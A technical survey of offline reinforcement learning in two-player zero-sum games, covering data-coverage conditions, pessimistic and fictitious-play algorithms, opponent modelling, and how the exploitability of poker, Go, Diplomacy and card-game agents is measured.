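In a one-step game, each player has two actions, and the column player pays the row player the amount in the table. The recordings cover only the table's diagonal.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | ? |
| Row 2 | ? | 0 |

Suppose the row player scores 1 by playing row 1 against column 2, and −1 by playing row 2 against column 1. Row 1 is then the better row whatever the column player does, column 1 is the better column, and the equilibrium is row 1 with column 1. If the two signs are swapped, the equilibrium is row 2 with column 2. Both games have value 0 and produce identical recordings.

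A row player who chooses row 1 with probability $p$ can lose $1-p$ in the first game, when the opponent picks column 1, and $p$ in the second, when the opponent picks column 2. The two losses add up to 1, so every row policy loses at least 1/2 in one of the games, no matter how many recordings the dataset contains.

The recordings contain the equilibrium of each game. That would be enough for a single agent, since offline methods can find a good policy from data that cover an optimal one. In a game, the learner also needs information about how an opponent could exploit that policy and what rewards its own alternatives would bring.

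### Unilateral coverage

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, worked out how much more the data must contain. For some equilibrium $(\mu^*,\nu^*)$, the data must cover every situation and pair of actions that can arise when $\mu^*$ plays against any opponent, and when any player plays against $\nu^*$. This is unilateral coverage, because only one side deviates at a time. Its quality is the largest ratio

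$$C^* = \max_{\mu,\nu,s,a,b}\left\{\frac{d^{\mu^*,\nu}(s,a,b)}{d^{\mathcal D}(s,a,b)},\ \frac{d^{\mu,\nu^*}(s,a,b)}{d^{\mathcal D}(s,a,b)}\right\},$$

where $d$ is the probability that a state and pair of actions come up at a given step, under the named policies or in the data $\mathcal D$. (If there are several equilibria, $C^*$ uses the one with the smallest ratio.)

In the first of the two games, unilateral coverage requires three of the four cells. The exception is row 2, column 2, where both players deviate from the equilibrium. If each player has ten actions and the equilibrium is deterministic, unilateral coverage requires 19 of the 100 cells. But if both equilibrium policies use every action, as in rock-paper-scissors, it requires every cell.

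Cui and Du prove that no weaker coverage condition is enough in general. Their proof uses two games that both have payoffs of 0.25 and 0.5 in the first row and 0.75 in the second row's second column. The remaining payoff is 0 in one game and 1 in the other. If a learner has no data on that cell, then in one of the games the two players can gain a combined total of at least 0.25 by deviating from the strategies it learns. This is a worst-case result, and some games need less coverage. For example, if the data show that row 1 earns the highest payoff the rules allow against every column, the row player needs no data on row 2.

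Recordings of pure equilibrium play usually fail the condition, as they do in the ten-step game, where nobody ever enters the side line. Adding games in which the opponent enters it would help even if the recorded players blundered half the time. A clone would copy the blunders, whereas the rewards tell an offline learner which replies were refutations. (Without rewards, as the work on cloning found, the coverage that matters depends on the policies the learner might end up with.)

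The condition is awkward to use because, as *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) points out, checking it requires the equilibrium that the learner is trying to find. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) extends the condition to zero-sum games with private information, where the necessary coverage also depends on what each player knows.

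### Pessimistic value estimates

Even covered combinations may be rare, and a few lucky results can make a bad action look good. The usual protection is pessimism, which means lowering each estimate by an amount that reflects how little data supports it. Cui and Du's algorithm, Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration, starts at the last step of the game and works backwards. For player one it computes

$$\underline{Q}(s,a,b) = r(s,a,b) + \hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[\underline{V}(s')\big] - c\,\frac{H}{\sqrt{n(s,a,b)}},$$

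where $n(s,a,b)$ counts how often the combination occurs at that step, $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ averages over the recorded next states, $H$ is the number of steps and $c$ contains a logarithmic factor. A combination with 100 records gets a penalty ten times as large as one with 10,000. No estimate may fall below the lowest possible return.

At each state, the algorithm treats the table of $\underline{Q}$ values as a one-step game and solves it. The solution gives player one's policy $\underline\mu$ at that state, and the game's value becomes the $\underline{V}(s)$ used to compute the previous step. A separate calculation for player two adds the penalty instead of subtracting it, because high values are bad for that player.

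In the opening example, a pessimistic algorithm fills both unknown cells with −1, the lowest payoff. The row player then chooses each row half the time, which guarantees an expected payoff of −1/2, the best possible with those data. If the data also include the two off-diagonal cells of the first game, the algorithm picks row 1, even without the cell where both players deviate.

The proof shows where unilateral coverage comes in. Let $\underline\nu$ be the opponent's equilibrium policy in the pessimistic game. With high probability,

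$$v^* - \min_\nu V^{\underline\mu,\nu} \;\le\; V^{\mu^*,\underline\nu} - \underline{V} \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu^*,\underline\nu}\big[\text{sum of penalties}\big].$$

The left side is the exploitability of $\underline\mu$. The first inequality holds because $\mu^*$ earns at least $v^*$ against any opponent, while $\underline{V}$ never exceeds what $\underline\mu$ guarantees in the true game. The second holds because $\underline\mu$ does at least as well against $\underline\nu$ in the pessimistic game as $\mu^*$ would, so $\underline{V}$ can fall below the true value of $\mu^*$ against $\underline\nu$ only because of penalties and estimation errors. The exploitability is therefore small if the penalties are small in games between the equilibrium policy and one deviating opponent, and unilateral coverage requires the data to contain these games.

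A refined version of the algorithm brings the combined gap of both players down to the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*\,|S|\,|A|\,|B|\,H^3}{n}},$$

with $n$ the number of recorded games and $|S|$, $|A|$ and $|B|$ the numbers of states and of each player's actions. When players take turns, the factor $|A||B|$ disappears and the bound is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

Explicit pessimism is unnecessary in some games that penalise both players for moving away from a reference policy. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, fit the payoffs by least squares and solve the resulting game directly. The penalty makes best responses change gradually, so small errors in the payoffs have little effect. With $n$ samples, the gap shrinks like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so making it ten times smaller takes about ten times as much data instead of a hundred times as much. Their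 result is for one-step games, and *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* covers longer ones. Unilateral coverage is still necessary. The guarantee also assumes that an attacker is penalised for moving away from the reference policy, which a real exploiter would not be.

### Offline Fictitious Self-Play

Tables of counts are impractical in large games. *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works with neural networks. It adapts fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly finds a best response to the average of the other's past strategies. This normally requires playing new games against each new average, but the method simulates them by reweighting the games in the dataset.

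Each record gets the weight

$$w = \prod_j \frac{\nu_{\text{new}}(b_j \mid s_j)}{\nu_{\mathcal{D}}(b_j \mid s_j)},$$

where the product runs over the opponent's moves up to that point, $\nu_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the behaviour opponent and $\nu_{\text{new}}$ is the opponent to simulate. If the recorded players threw rock 60 per cent of the time and the simulated one throws it a third of the time, rounds with rock get a weight of $0.333/0.6 \approx 0.56$. The weights can become extreme in longer games. Five moves that are each three times likelier under the new policy give a weight of 243, so a handful of records may dominate. To keep training stable, the program draws records with probability proportional to their weights instead of multiplying the loss by them. No weight can simulate a move that the recorded opponents never made.

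Each player learns an approximate best response from the reweighted data by offline reinforcement learning, which estimates the long-run reward of actions from recordings. The default method is conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimates for actions that are rare in the data. The program then updates the average strategies, giving the $k$-th best response a weight of $1/k$, and repeats the process. The finished agent picks one of its stored policies at random before each game.

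Averaging best responses matters because a single best response is easy to exploit. Ordinary offline reinforcement learning, trained on rock-paper-scissors records with 60 per cent rock, learns to play paper every time and loses every round to an opponent who plays scissors. Offline Fictitious Self-Play came close to the equilibrium.

Chen, Xie and colleagues also tested the method on two kinds of poker, Leduc and a larger version of Kuhn poker, and on the board game Oshi Zumo. Each dataset had 10,000 games by players ranging from random to expert, and most datasets did not cover the whole game. In most cases the method had a lower NashConv (summed exploitability) than cloning and two earlier offline solvers. On purely expert data it only matched cloning, which the team attributes to experts' games varying too little to leave room for improvement. This fits the theory, since good players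 rarely deviate in ways their opponents can punish.

### Where partial coverage hurts

The team's simplest example of missing data adds a second rock action, Rock2, for one player. The dataset contains it only against scissors, where it wins. Without a penalty for rare actions, the learner predicts that Rock2 always wins and plays it every time, so an opponent can win every round with paper. With the penalty, those wins have little effect on the learner's policy, which ends up close to equilibrium.

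Restricting a learner to recorded actions can also leave it exploitable. The 2024 version of *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* describes a dataset in which player two plays only rock, against rock and paper. A learner restricted to those actions must keep playing rock and lose to paper, although any other throw would do better. The paper found the same problem in Leduc poker. When a dataset had gaps, an equilibrium computed only for the part of the game it covered was highly exploitable in the full game. On the sparsest dataset, the paper's method failed completely with no penalty on unrecorded actions, but too strong a penalty also made the results worse.

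Nguyen and Wellman (2026), in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, assume that no dataset covers a policy and all its deviations in a large game, so they look for the candidate most likely to be close to an equilibrium. They train several neural networks to predict the game from the data and use the networks' disagreement to measure uncertainty. The method penalises policies that lead into uncertain situations, both in expected play and when the other player acts at random.

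Nguyen and Wellman tested their solver on a two-player bargaining game that isn't zero-sum. Given a dataset of 2,000 random games, it found a solution from which a player could gain 1.40 on average by deviating, compared with 2.79 for a similar solver without the cautious features. With recordings of equilibrium players, the figures were 0.64 and 0.96, though this difference is less certain. Moderate caution worked best here too, and in a test with 1,000 random games, raising the penalty weight from 4 to 6 increased the possible gain from 2.12 to 3.75. As with ARDT's $\alpha$, a user has to choose the degree of caution, and they don't know whether their settings would suit other games.

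In *Constrained Exploitability Descent*, Lu, Zhu and Zhao (2025) lower exploitability directly while keeping the policy near the recorded one. They prove that one player's policy ends up with the equilibrium property if transitions are deterministic and the dataset has uniform coverage, meaning it includes every pair of actions in every state. In experiments with uneven coverage, the method still gradually improved on the recorded policy.

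### A ball game against people

Chen, Xie and colleagues also trained a robot arm to stop balls that people threw at three baskets. The training data consisted of 50 expert games and 150 poor ones, in which the robot moved at random and the throwers often missed the baskets. Ten people then threw 20 balls at each basket against each policy. The table shows the share of throws on which the robot won.

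| Method | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Cloning of won games only | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Offline Fictitious Self-Play | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The lowest figure in each row roughly measures exploitability, because a thrower who found the weakest basket could aim there every time. By that measure, conservative Q-learning falls from 0.68 to 0.40, while Offline Fictitious Self-Play falls only from 0.82 to 0.75. With 20 throws per basket, 0.75 and 0.40 are 15 and 8 wins, so Offline Fictitious Self-Play's advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

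The team attributes the weaker results to overfitting to the recorded throwers. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because conservative Q-learning did best at basket 2, the rarest target in the data, and worst at basket 1, which was nearly three times as common. The throwers were also not trained to beat any particular policy.

### Recognising the opponent

An equilibrium policy gives up profit against weak opponents. Offline opponent modelling aims to recover it by learning how to recognise an opponent and respond. Jing, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Offline Opponent Modeling with In-Context Learning*, use recordings of a set of fixed opponents, each facing a player who knew roughly the best response to it. Their method, Transformer Against Opponents (TAO), has three stages:

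1. An encoder turns an opponent's recorded play into a list of numbers. It learns to place games by the same opponent close together and games by different opponents far apart. The numbers must also help a second network to predict the opponent's actions in another game.
2. A transformer like the Decision Transformer learns to imitate the near-best response, given fragments of several games by that opponent.
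3. In use, the program keeps a window of the current opponent's most recent games and feeds fragments of them to the model. The network's weights don't change, so all adaptation is in context, meaning that it comes from the input alone.

Jing and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this is equivalent to posterior sampling. The model in effect draws an opponent according to how well that opponent fits the evidence, then plays the response to that opponent. They also prove that recognition converges when the real opponent is in the training data. In a soccer game and a three-player game of moving particles, TAO adapted faster and better than earlier methods, especially to opponents it had not seen in training.

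Suppose a model learns rock-paper-scissors from data in which opponents always throw rock or always throw paper, so the recorded responses are paper and scissors. One throw is enough to identify either opponent, and the model can then win every later round, while the maximin policy would average 0. But a new opponent who always throws scissors fits neither type, and the right response, rock, is missing from the data. Of the two responses the model learned, paper loses and scissors ties. TAO's good results against unseen opponents suggest that the right responses to them resembled ones it had learned.

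A deceptive opponent is more dangerous because it chooses what goes into the window. Suppose a simplified model can beat all three constant throwers by playing the best response to the most common throw in the last five rounds. The deceiver throws rock until the model settles on paper, then switches to scissors and wins three rounds before the model plays rock. By then the deceiver has switched to paper. Because it knows the last five throws, it can predict every response and win every round after the setup. Posterior sampling adds some randomness when the evidence is mixed, but a deceiver can first repeat one throw until the evidence is one-sided. TAO's convergence proof doesn't apply here because it assumes an opponent with a fixed policy.

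In-context adaptation also works at a larger scale. *Human-level Competitive Pokémon Via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning With Transformers* trains sequence models on more than a decade of human battles, and the models adapt to an opponent using only the history of play. Training starts with imitation, moves to offline reinforcement learning, and then adds self-play data, which can include situations missing from the human recordings.

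*Conservative Offline Policy Adaptation in Multiagent Games* also adapts a policy to a recorded opponent, but maximises its result against the most harmful model of that opponent consistent with the data. Where the recordings show how the opponent plays, the policy can exploit it, and elsewhere the policy prepares for the most harmful reply. This covers gaps in the data about the opponent, but not changes in the opponent's play since the recordings.

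## Measuring how far a policy can be exploited

Measuring a policy's exploitability requires finding a best response to it. In small games, a program can compute one exactly. In large games, researchers build the strongest exploiter they can and report how well it does, so the result depends heavily on how they built it.

### Why win rates are not enough

A policy's win rate depends on which opponents the tester chooses. Schmid (2021) points out in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that one policy may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first, so a different pool of opponents can produce a different ranking. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) adds that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, which exploit those opponents' particular flaws but have serious flaws of their own.

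Testing a policy against a near-equilibrium opponent can miss most of the policy's weakness, because equilibrium play limits a player's own losses without targeting the other player's mistakes. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an agent on 100,000 games of Leduc poker by ordinary reinforcement learning, then played it against a near-equilibrium policy. The near-equilibrium policy won 0.72 per game on average. Exact best responses would have won 2.39, slightly more than best responses win against a player who moves at random.

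Exploitability alone can also be misleading. A strong chess program that loses to one obscure line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest reporting as well how much training an exploiter needed before it started to win.

### Exact best responses

The exact calculation starts from finished games, whose payoffs are known, and works backwards. Where the exploiter moves, the program picks the move with the best result for the exploiter. Where the target policy moves, the program averages the results using that policy's action probabilities, and it treats dice rolls and card deals the same way. The value at the starting position is the most the exploiter can earn on average.

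When cards are hidden, the exploiter can't choose a different action for each hand the target might hold, so the program has to compare actions by their average result over all those hands.

Adding up both players' exploitability in a zero-sum game does not require knowing the game's value, $v^*$, because it cancels. But the calculation has to visit the whole game tree. According to Timbers and colleagues, this takes 30 microseconds in Leduc poker and is barely feasible in two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes and about $10^{14}$ decision points. No-limit hold'em, where players can bet any amount they have, has around $10^{160}$ decision points, and Go has roughly $10^{170}$.

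Better software has extended the exact method to somewhat larger games. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) released exact calculations for five large games and used them to compare more than 7,000 training runs. Several families of methods designed specifically for games with hidden information did no better than generic reinforcement learning, which many researchers had assumed would fail in such games.

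For anything larger, a researcher has to settle for some exploiter $\hat\nu$ that may not be the best. Whatever method produced it,

$$v^* - V^{\mu,\hat\nu} \;\le\; v^* - \min_{\nu} V^{\mu,\nu}.$$

The left side is what the exploiter achieves and the right side is the true exploitability, so the measurement is a lower bound. A high figure proves the policy is weak, but a low one may mean either that the policy is strong or that the exploiter is weak.

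### Local best response in poker

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a cheap exploiter for poker called local best response. It needs no training, but it does need the target's action probabilities for every hand the target could hold. On each turn it goes through four steps:

1. It updates the probability $p(h)$ of each of the 1,326 possible two-card hands. At the start, all hands that don't conflict with its own cards are equally likely. After the target takes action $a$ in situation $s$, Bayes' rule multiplies $p(h)$ by the target's probability of choosing $a$ with hand $h$, and the program rescales the results to add up to 1.
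2. It values a call. If $P$ is the pot, $c$ the number of chips needed to match the target's bet and $w$ the chance of having the better hand at the end, a call is worth $wP - (1-w)c$.
3. It values each bet of size $x$. If the target folds with probability $f$, and $w'$ is the chance of beating the hands that don't fold, the bet is worth
$$fP + (1-f)\big[w'(P+x) - (1-w')(c+x)\big].$$
4. It takes the action with the highest value, or folds if no action is worth more than 0.

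For example, suppose the pot is 10, there is no bet to match and the exploiter has a 40 per cent chance of winning. Checking (a call that costs nothing) is worth 4. If the exploiter bets 10, the target folds its weaker hands, and the exploiter beats the rest only 20 per cent of the time. The bet is worth 3 if the target folds half its hands and 5.8 if it folds 70 per cent. The exploiter therefore bluffs only against a target that folds too often.

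Local best response looks just one action ahead and assumes that neither player will bet again. That assumption is often wrong, but it cannot make the target look weaker than it is. The method plays legal poker against the target, so its average winnings can't exceed those of a true best response.

Lisý and Bowling used it on four bots from the annual computer poker competition, including the second- and third-placed bots of 2016. With its best settings, it won between 3,302 and 5,062 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A player who folds every hand immediately loses 750, so all four bots were more than four times as exploitable as that player. Yet matches among the top three bots of 2016 had been decided by margins below 24. Act1, the least exploitable of the four, had lost to Slumbot, another of the four, in the competition.

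The bots used near-equilibrium strategies computed for simplified games, which treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. Most of the bots' losses came from merging the hands. Local best response won most of its chips even when it used only bet sizes that the simplified games almost always included.

The same experiments show how loose the lower bound can be. Against one bot, local best response won 5,062 when it had to check or call in the first two of the four betting rounds, but only 619 when it could bet from the start. It bet too much before it had learned anything about the target's cards. Extra options can therefore reduce this exploiter's winnings, which could never happen with a true best response.

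Lisý and Bowling also tested a bot that distinguished all hands but knew only a few bet sizes. When restricted to the same bet sizes, local best response lost 536 per hand to the bot, while a full best response won 90. When given 56 betting options in the last two rounds, local best response won 2,403. A tester who saw only the first result might have thought the bot was very hard to exploit.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) reported in *OpenHoldem*, a toolkit for poker research, that local best response lost about 336 per hand to their reinforcement learning agent. They took this as evidence of low exploitability, though they acknowledged that it did not prove the agent flawless. Their claim looks too strong, because the bot in the previous example beat local best response by more and was still highly exploitable.

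*Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) still uses the method. Its exploiter must check or call in the first two rounds, and can then fold, call, bet the pot or bet everything.

### Learning a best response with search

Local best response depends on a rule of thumb that makes sense only in poker. Timbers and colleagues developed approximate best response, which replaces that rule with learning and can be used in any two-player zero-sum game. It resembles AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win, and a tree search uses it to look several moves ahead. The exploiter plays many games against the target, and the network learns to predict the moves the search chose and the final results.

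During the search, the program predicts the target's replies using the target's own policy. If the target has hidden cards, the program samples possible hands from their exact probabilities given the target's play so far. It doesn't use the real hand, because an exploiter that knew the real hand would win more than any legal player could.

In small games, the team could compare the learned exploiter with the exact answer. Against a random player in Leduc poker, the exploiter found 99.6 per cent of the available gain when it stored a separate estimate for each situation, and 86 per cent when it used a neural network. In the bluffing game Liar's Dice, the figures were 97 and 94 per cent.

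In two-player Texas hold'em, the learned exploiter found 99 per cent of the exploitability of a random player, and local best response found 65 per cent. Against a player who always calls, local best response found 99 per cent and the learned exploiter 69 per cent. Local best response values its actions as if both players would only check or call from then on, which is exactly how this target plays. Neither exploiter was better against every target, which is a good reason to use several exploiters.

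The team then trained its own version of AlphaZero and tried to exploit it. In chess, the exploiter beat a checkpoint from early in training but not later ones. Timbers and colleagues think the exploiter never won a game against the later checkpoints and so had nothing to learn from. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that those checkpoints had no weaknesses.

In Go, the exploiter learned to win however much search the target used, though more search meant that it took longer to find the exploit. The target was a strong player that won every test game against two established Go programs. The exploit relied on scoring. The exploiter steered the game towards a nearly full board on which the target wrongly expected to win, and both players then passed. Human players would have removed the dead stones and awarded the game to the target, but the software counted them. (Later attacks on Go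 programs did not all depend on scoring in this way.)

All this takes a lot of computation. The experiments on large games used 68 of Google's AI chips for a day. In Leduc poker, the learned method took about five million times as long as the exact one, so it makes sense only where an exact calculation is impossible.

### Reinforcement learning against a frozen policy

An exploiter can also do without the search. Once the target policy $\mu$ is frozen, so that it no longer learns, it behaves like part of the environment. The exploiter then faces a problem with a single agent, in which its action $b$ leads to the next state and reward with

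$$P(s' \mid s,b) = \sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\,T(s' \mid s,a,b), \qquad r_2(s,b) = -\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\,r(s,a,b).$$

Any standard reinforcement learning method can be used on this problem, and it needs only the ability to play against the target. (If the target remembers earlier moves, as a Decision Transformer does, the state has to include them.)

Exploiting a policy is easier than making one that is hard to exploit. A frozen policy always has a deterministic best response, so the exploiter doesn't have to balance the probabilities of its actions as an equilibrium player would.

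*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how much the choice of exploiter matters. In the board game Diplomacy, players secretly write orders for all their units and then reveal them at the same time. The team trained an agent, DORA, entirely by self-play on a two-player version, France against Austria. DORA averaged 78 per cent against top human players over 26 games, after a correction for luck, even though the humans could practise against it as much as they liked.

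The team then trained three exploiters. One used a standard reinforcement learning method and treated DORA as a black box. The other two started with copies of DORA's networks and continued its training method against a frozen DORA. One of these updated only its estimates of how good each position was, and the other also learned which orders to consider. The table shows how often each exploiter won, with and without DORA searching for additional orders during the game.

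| Exploiter | DORA | DORA with extra search |
|---|---|---|
| DORA's networks, learns values only | 65.7% | 60.5% |
| Black box | 77.0% | not tested |
| DORA's networks, learns values and orders | 90.5% | 85.8% |

If the team had trained only the first exploiter, DORA with extra search would have appeared to lose about 60 per cent of its games to a determined opponent. The third exploiter raised that to nearly 86 per cent with DORA unchanged, and a better one might raise it again. The black-box exploiter did better than the one that started from DORA's networks but kept its original choice of orders, so access to the target's weights did not by itself produce a stronger exploiter.

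### Cloning the target first

Attackers can also use imitation when the agent they want to exploit is slow. In earlier work on seven-player Diplomacy, the agent took several seconds per move, so researchers trained a fast clone of it and then trained an exploiter against the clone. This saves time, but the exploiter may learn to exploit mistakes that only the clone makes. Bakhtin and colleagues avoided this problem by making training fast enough to use the real agent.

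An exploiter can also start from a clone. In *Learning to Beat ByteRL*, Haluška and Schmid (2024) did this with ByteRL, the leading agent for Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI research. Each player chooses a 30-card deck and then uses it in a battle. ByteRL had learned the game by self-play, and a version for the commercial card game Hearthstone had beaten one of China's top ten players.

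Haluška and Schmid recorded more than 125,000 matches between two copies of ByteRL and trained clones on the roughly 3.5 million pairs of situations and actions from those matches. The best clone won 42.4 per cent of 1,000 matches against ByteRL, even though, unlike ByteRL, it had no memory of earlier turns. They then trained this clone further by reinforcement learning against ByteRL. For comparison, they trained other exploiters from random starting weights.

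To control the difficulty, the experiments limited the number of card pools players could build their decks from. The table gives each exploiter's average win rate over five runs.

| Card pools | Starting from the clone | Starting from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 90.4% | 81.2% |
| 64 | 82.2% | 78.0% |
| 128 | 80.3% | 81.2% |
| 256 | 80.1% | 72.0% |
| 512 | 73.4% | 53.3% |
| 1,024 | 54.2% | 41.8% |

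The clone was most useful when there were many card pools. With 1,024, the exploiter that started from random weights didn't reach the level of the original clone. With 128 pools or fewer, the final win rates were closer, but starting from random weights took more than twice as long to reach 75 per cent. The game gives a reward only at the end, so an exploiter that almost always loses gets little information about what to change. A clone of the target wins often enough to start learning immediately. Making the clone doesn't require access to the target's weights, only recordings of its play.

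The results don't show how exploitable ByteRL is in the full game. ByteRL chose the decks for both sides, so the exploiters learned only the battle. The full game also generates new cards for every match. The exploiters' win rate fell as the number of pools grew, and 54.2 per cent over 500 matches is only about two standard errors above an even score. But training stopped once an exploiter averaged more than 75 per cent in its recent tests, so longer training would probably have raised the higher figures in the table.

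### Following exploitability during training

Researchers can test a policy against an exploiter at several points in training to see whether the policy is becoming more robust. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Reasoning* for Solly, an agent that learned Liar's Poker by self-play. Each player holds a few hidden digits, and players take turns making increasingly high claims about how often some digit appears across all hands. When everyone else challenges a claim, the player who made it wins one unit from each opponent if it is true and pays each opponent one unit if it is false.

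In the three-player game, the team froze Solly at various stages of training and trained a separate exploiter for each seat, for a million steps, against two copies of it. Winning every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units per round. The exploiters won about 1.0 unit per round against a version of Solly with only 10,000 steps of training, and about 0.25 against the most experienced versions. A much larger exploiter network did no better.

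Solly evidently became harder for this kind of exploiter to beat. Its true exploitability may not have fallen as much, because a more experienced Solly may have weaknesses that take more than a million steps to find. Repeating the test with more steps at each stage would help to distinguish a real drop in exploitability from weaknesses that are harder to find.

In two-player games, Solly also did worse against an exploiter than against ordinary opponents. It won 60 and 55 per cent of its hands against two OpenAI language models of the time, 48 per cent against elite human players, and 44 per cent against an exploiter trained to beat it. The human result comes from only 100 hands, too few to tell whether the exploiter was a harder opponent than the humans.

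### Checking the exploiter

An exploiter may gain little because the policy is strong or because the exploiter is weak, so it helps to test the exploiter on policies whose exploitability is known. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), a study of learning in takeover auctions, does this in a game small enough for exact calculation. It mixes an equilibrium policy with random play in different proportions, computes the exploitability of each mixture and compares it with the gain that a learned exploiter finds over five training runs. The exploiter could detect weaknesses down to about 0.01. It found no gain in a larger game, so the study could argue that any weakness there was probably smaller than 0.01. This assumes that the exploiter works as well in the larger game, and the study describes the result as a lower bound.

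Another check is to train several exploiters by different methods. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which deals with games among thousands of agents, trains three and reports the largest gain. That gain changed by less than 1 per cent over the last 50 rounds of training. The other two exploiters gained at least 94 per cent as much as the best one in every game. This agreement is reassuring, but exploiters that learn in similar ways may all miss the same unusual strategy.

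### What a good report states

Two exploitability figures are comparable only if the tests behind them were similar. A good report therefore gives the following details.

- **Access to the target.** Local best response reads the target's probabilities for every possible hand, DORA's strongest exploiter began with its weights, and the ByteRL exploiters only needed to record and play matches. An exploit that requires no inside access is the more serious practical threat.
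- **Training budget.** This includes the number of games or steps, the computing time and the rule for stopping. The budget can easily exceed that of the target: in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, training a policy on one of the longer games took less than 4 hours, while estimating its exploitability took up to 12.
- **Starting weights.** An exploiter may start from random weights, a clone or the target itself. With 512 card pools, this choice alone changed the win rate against ByteRL by 20 percentage points.
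- **Number of exploiters.** The best of several gives a tighter bound, but the tester should run it again on new games before reporting its score. If 20 exploiters are all exactly as good as the target and each plays 100 games, the luckiest will typically win about 59 per cent.
- **Sampling temperature.** This setting controls how random the target's play is. At temperature $\tau$, a program raises each action's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales. At 0.5 instead of the usual 1, the rock-paper-scissors clone throws rock two thirds of the time instead of half, and its exploitability rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Near 0 it always throws rock.
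- **The score that counts as parity.** In two-player Diplomacy, France wins only about a third of games between equally strong agents, so 50 per cent means parity only if the exploiter plays both sides equally often. In the seven-player game, where other researchers have exploited cloned agents, an equal share is one seventh, or about 14 per cent.

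## What exploiters did to cloned game-playing agents

Some of the clearest evidence about exploiting clones comes from the board game Diplomacy. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, tested several closely related agents against trained exploiters and expert humans. They used the no-press version of the seven-player game, in which players can signal only through their moves.

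The board has 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. If a game ends in a draw, a player with $C_i$ centres scores

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}.$$

Three survivors with 16, 10 and 8 centres would score 61, 24 and 15 per cent. The scores in a game always add up to 100 per cent. In the exploitability tests, one exploiter played against six copies of the same agent, so an equal share was 14.3 per cent, and the exploiter was winning if it averaged more than that.

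### Four related agents

The oldest agent, DipNet, is a clone that Paquette and others trained in 2019 on more than 150,000 human games. Gray and colleagues built an improved clone, called the blueprint, with a better network. They trained it on 46,148 games, using only the moves of players with above-average ratings.

The paper's main agent, SearchBot, adds search to the blueprint. On each turn it lists the orders to which the blueprint assigns the highest probability for each player. It estimates the result of a combination of orders by letting the blueprint play on for two or three rounds of movement, then scoring the position with a network trained on human games. It simulates the turn hundreds or thousands of times, shifting each player's probabilities towards orders that would have done better, until they approximate an equilibrium for that turn. SearchBot then plays its own part of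 that equilibrium. Its average score was 26.6 per cent in 116 anonymous games against people on a Diplomacy website, where it ranked 17th of 901 players.

SearchBot takes at least a minute per turn even on its fastest settings, so the team trained its exploiter against a fast clone made from recordings of SearchBot playing against itself. The table gives the exploiters' average scores against all four agents.

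| Target | Origin | Trained exploiter | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | Clone of human games | not tested | 39.1% |
| Blueprint | Improved clone of human games | at least 54% | 22.5% |
| SearchBot-clone | Clone of SearchBot's games | at least 42% | not tested |
| SearchBot | Blueprint with search | not tested | 5.7% |

### The trained exploiters

Each exploiter started as a copy of its target and then trained by reinforcement learning against six frozen copies of that target. An exploiter that scores 54 per cent gains about 40 percentage points over an equal one-seventh share, out of a possible gain of about 86. Against the clone of SearchBot, the gain was about 28 points.

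Gray and colleagues ran the blueprint at a sampling temperature of 0.5, which they chose because it made the blueprint least exploitable, so its loss was not due to a careless choice of settings.

The 54 per cent figure is a lower bound, and the true figure may be much higher. The team also built a simple agent called BRBot, which considers the same likely orders as SearchBot but picks whichever does best if everyone else plays the blueprint. BRBot needed no training against its target and looked for an improvement only on the current turn, yet it scored 69.3 per cent against six blueprints. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the blueprint played against BRBot at a temperature of 0.1, which made it more predictable.

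The team also computed how much players could gain by changing their orders for a single turn if everyone then followed the blueprint. By this measure, the blueprint's choice of orders was only slightly less exploitable than choosing at random from 50 plausible candidates. It had evidently learned which orders people consider, but not how often to choose each one so that opponents couldn't easily exploit it.

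### The human experts

Gray and colleagues invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to look for weaknesses in three agents: DipNet, the blueprint and SearchBot. The two played 35 games against each agent, five as each country. For each country they played the agents in that order, so before facing SearchBot they had already practised against the blueprint it builds on.

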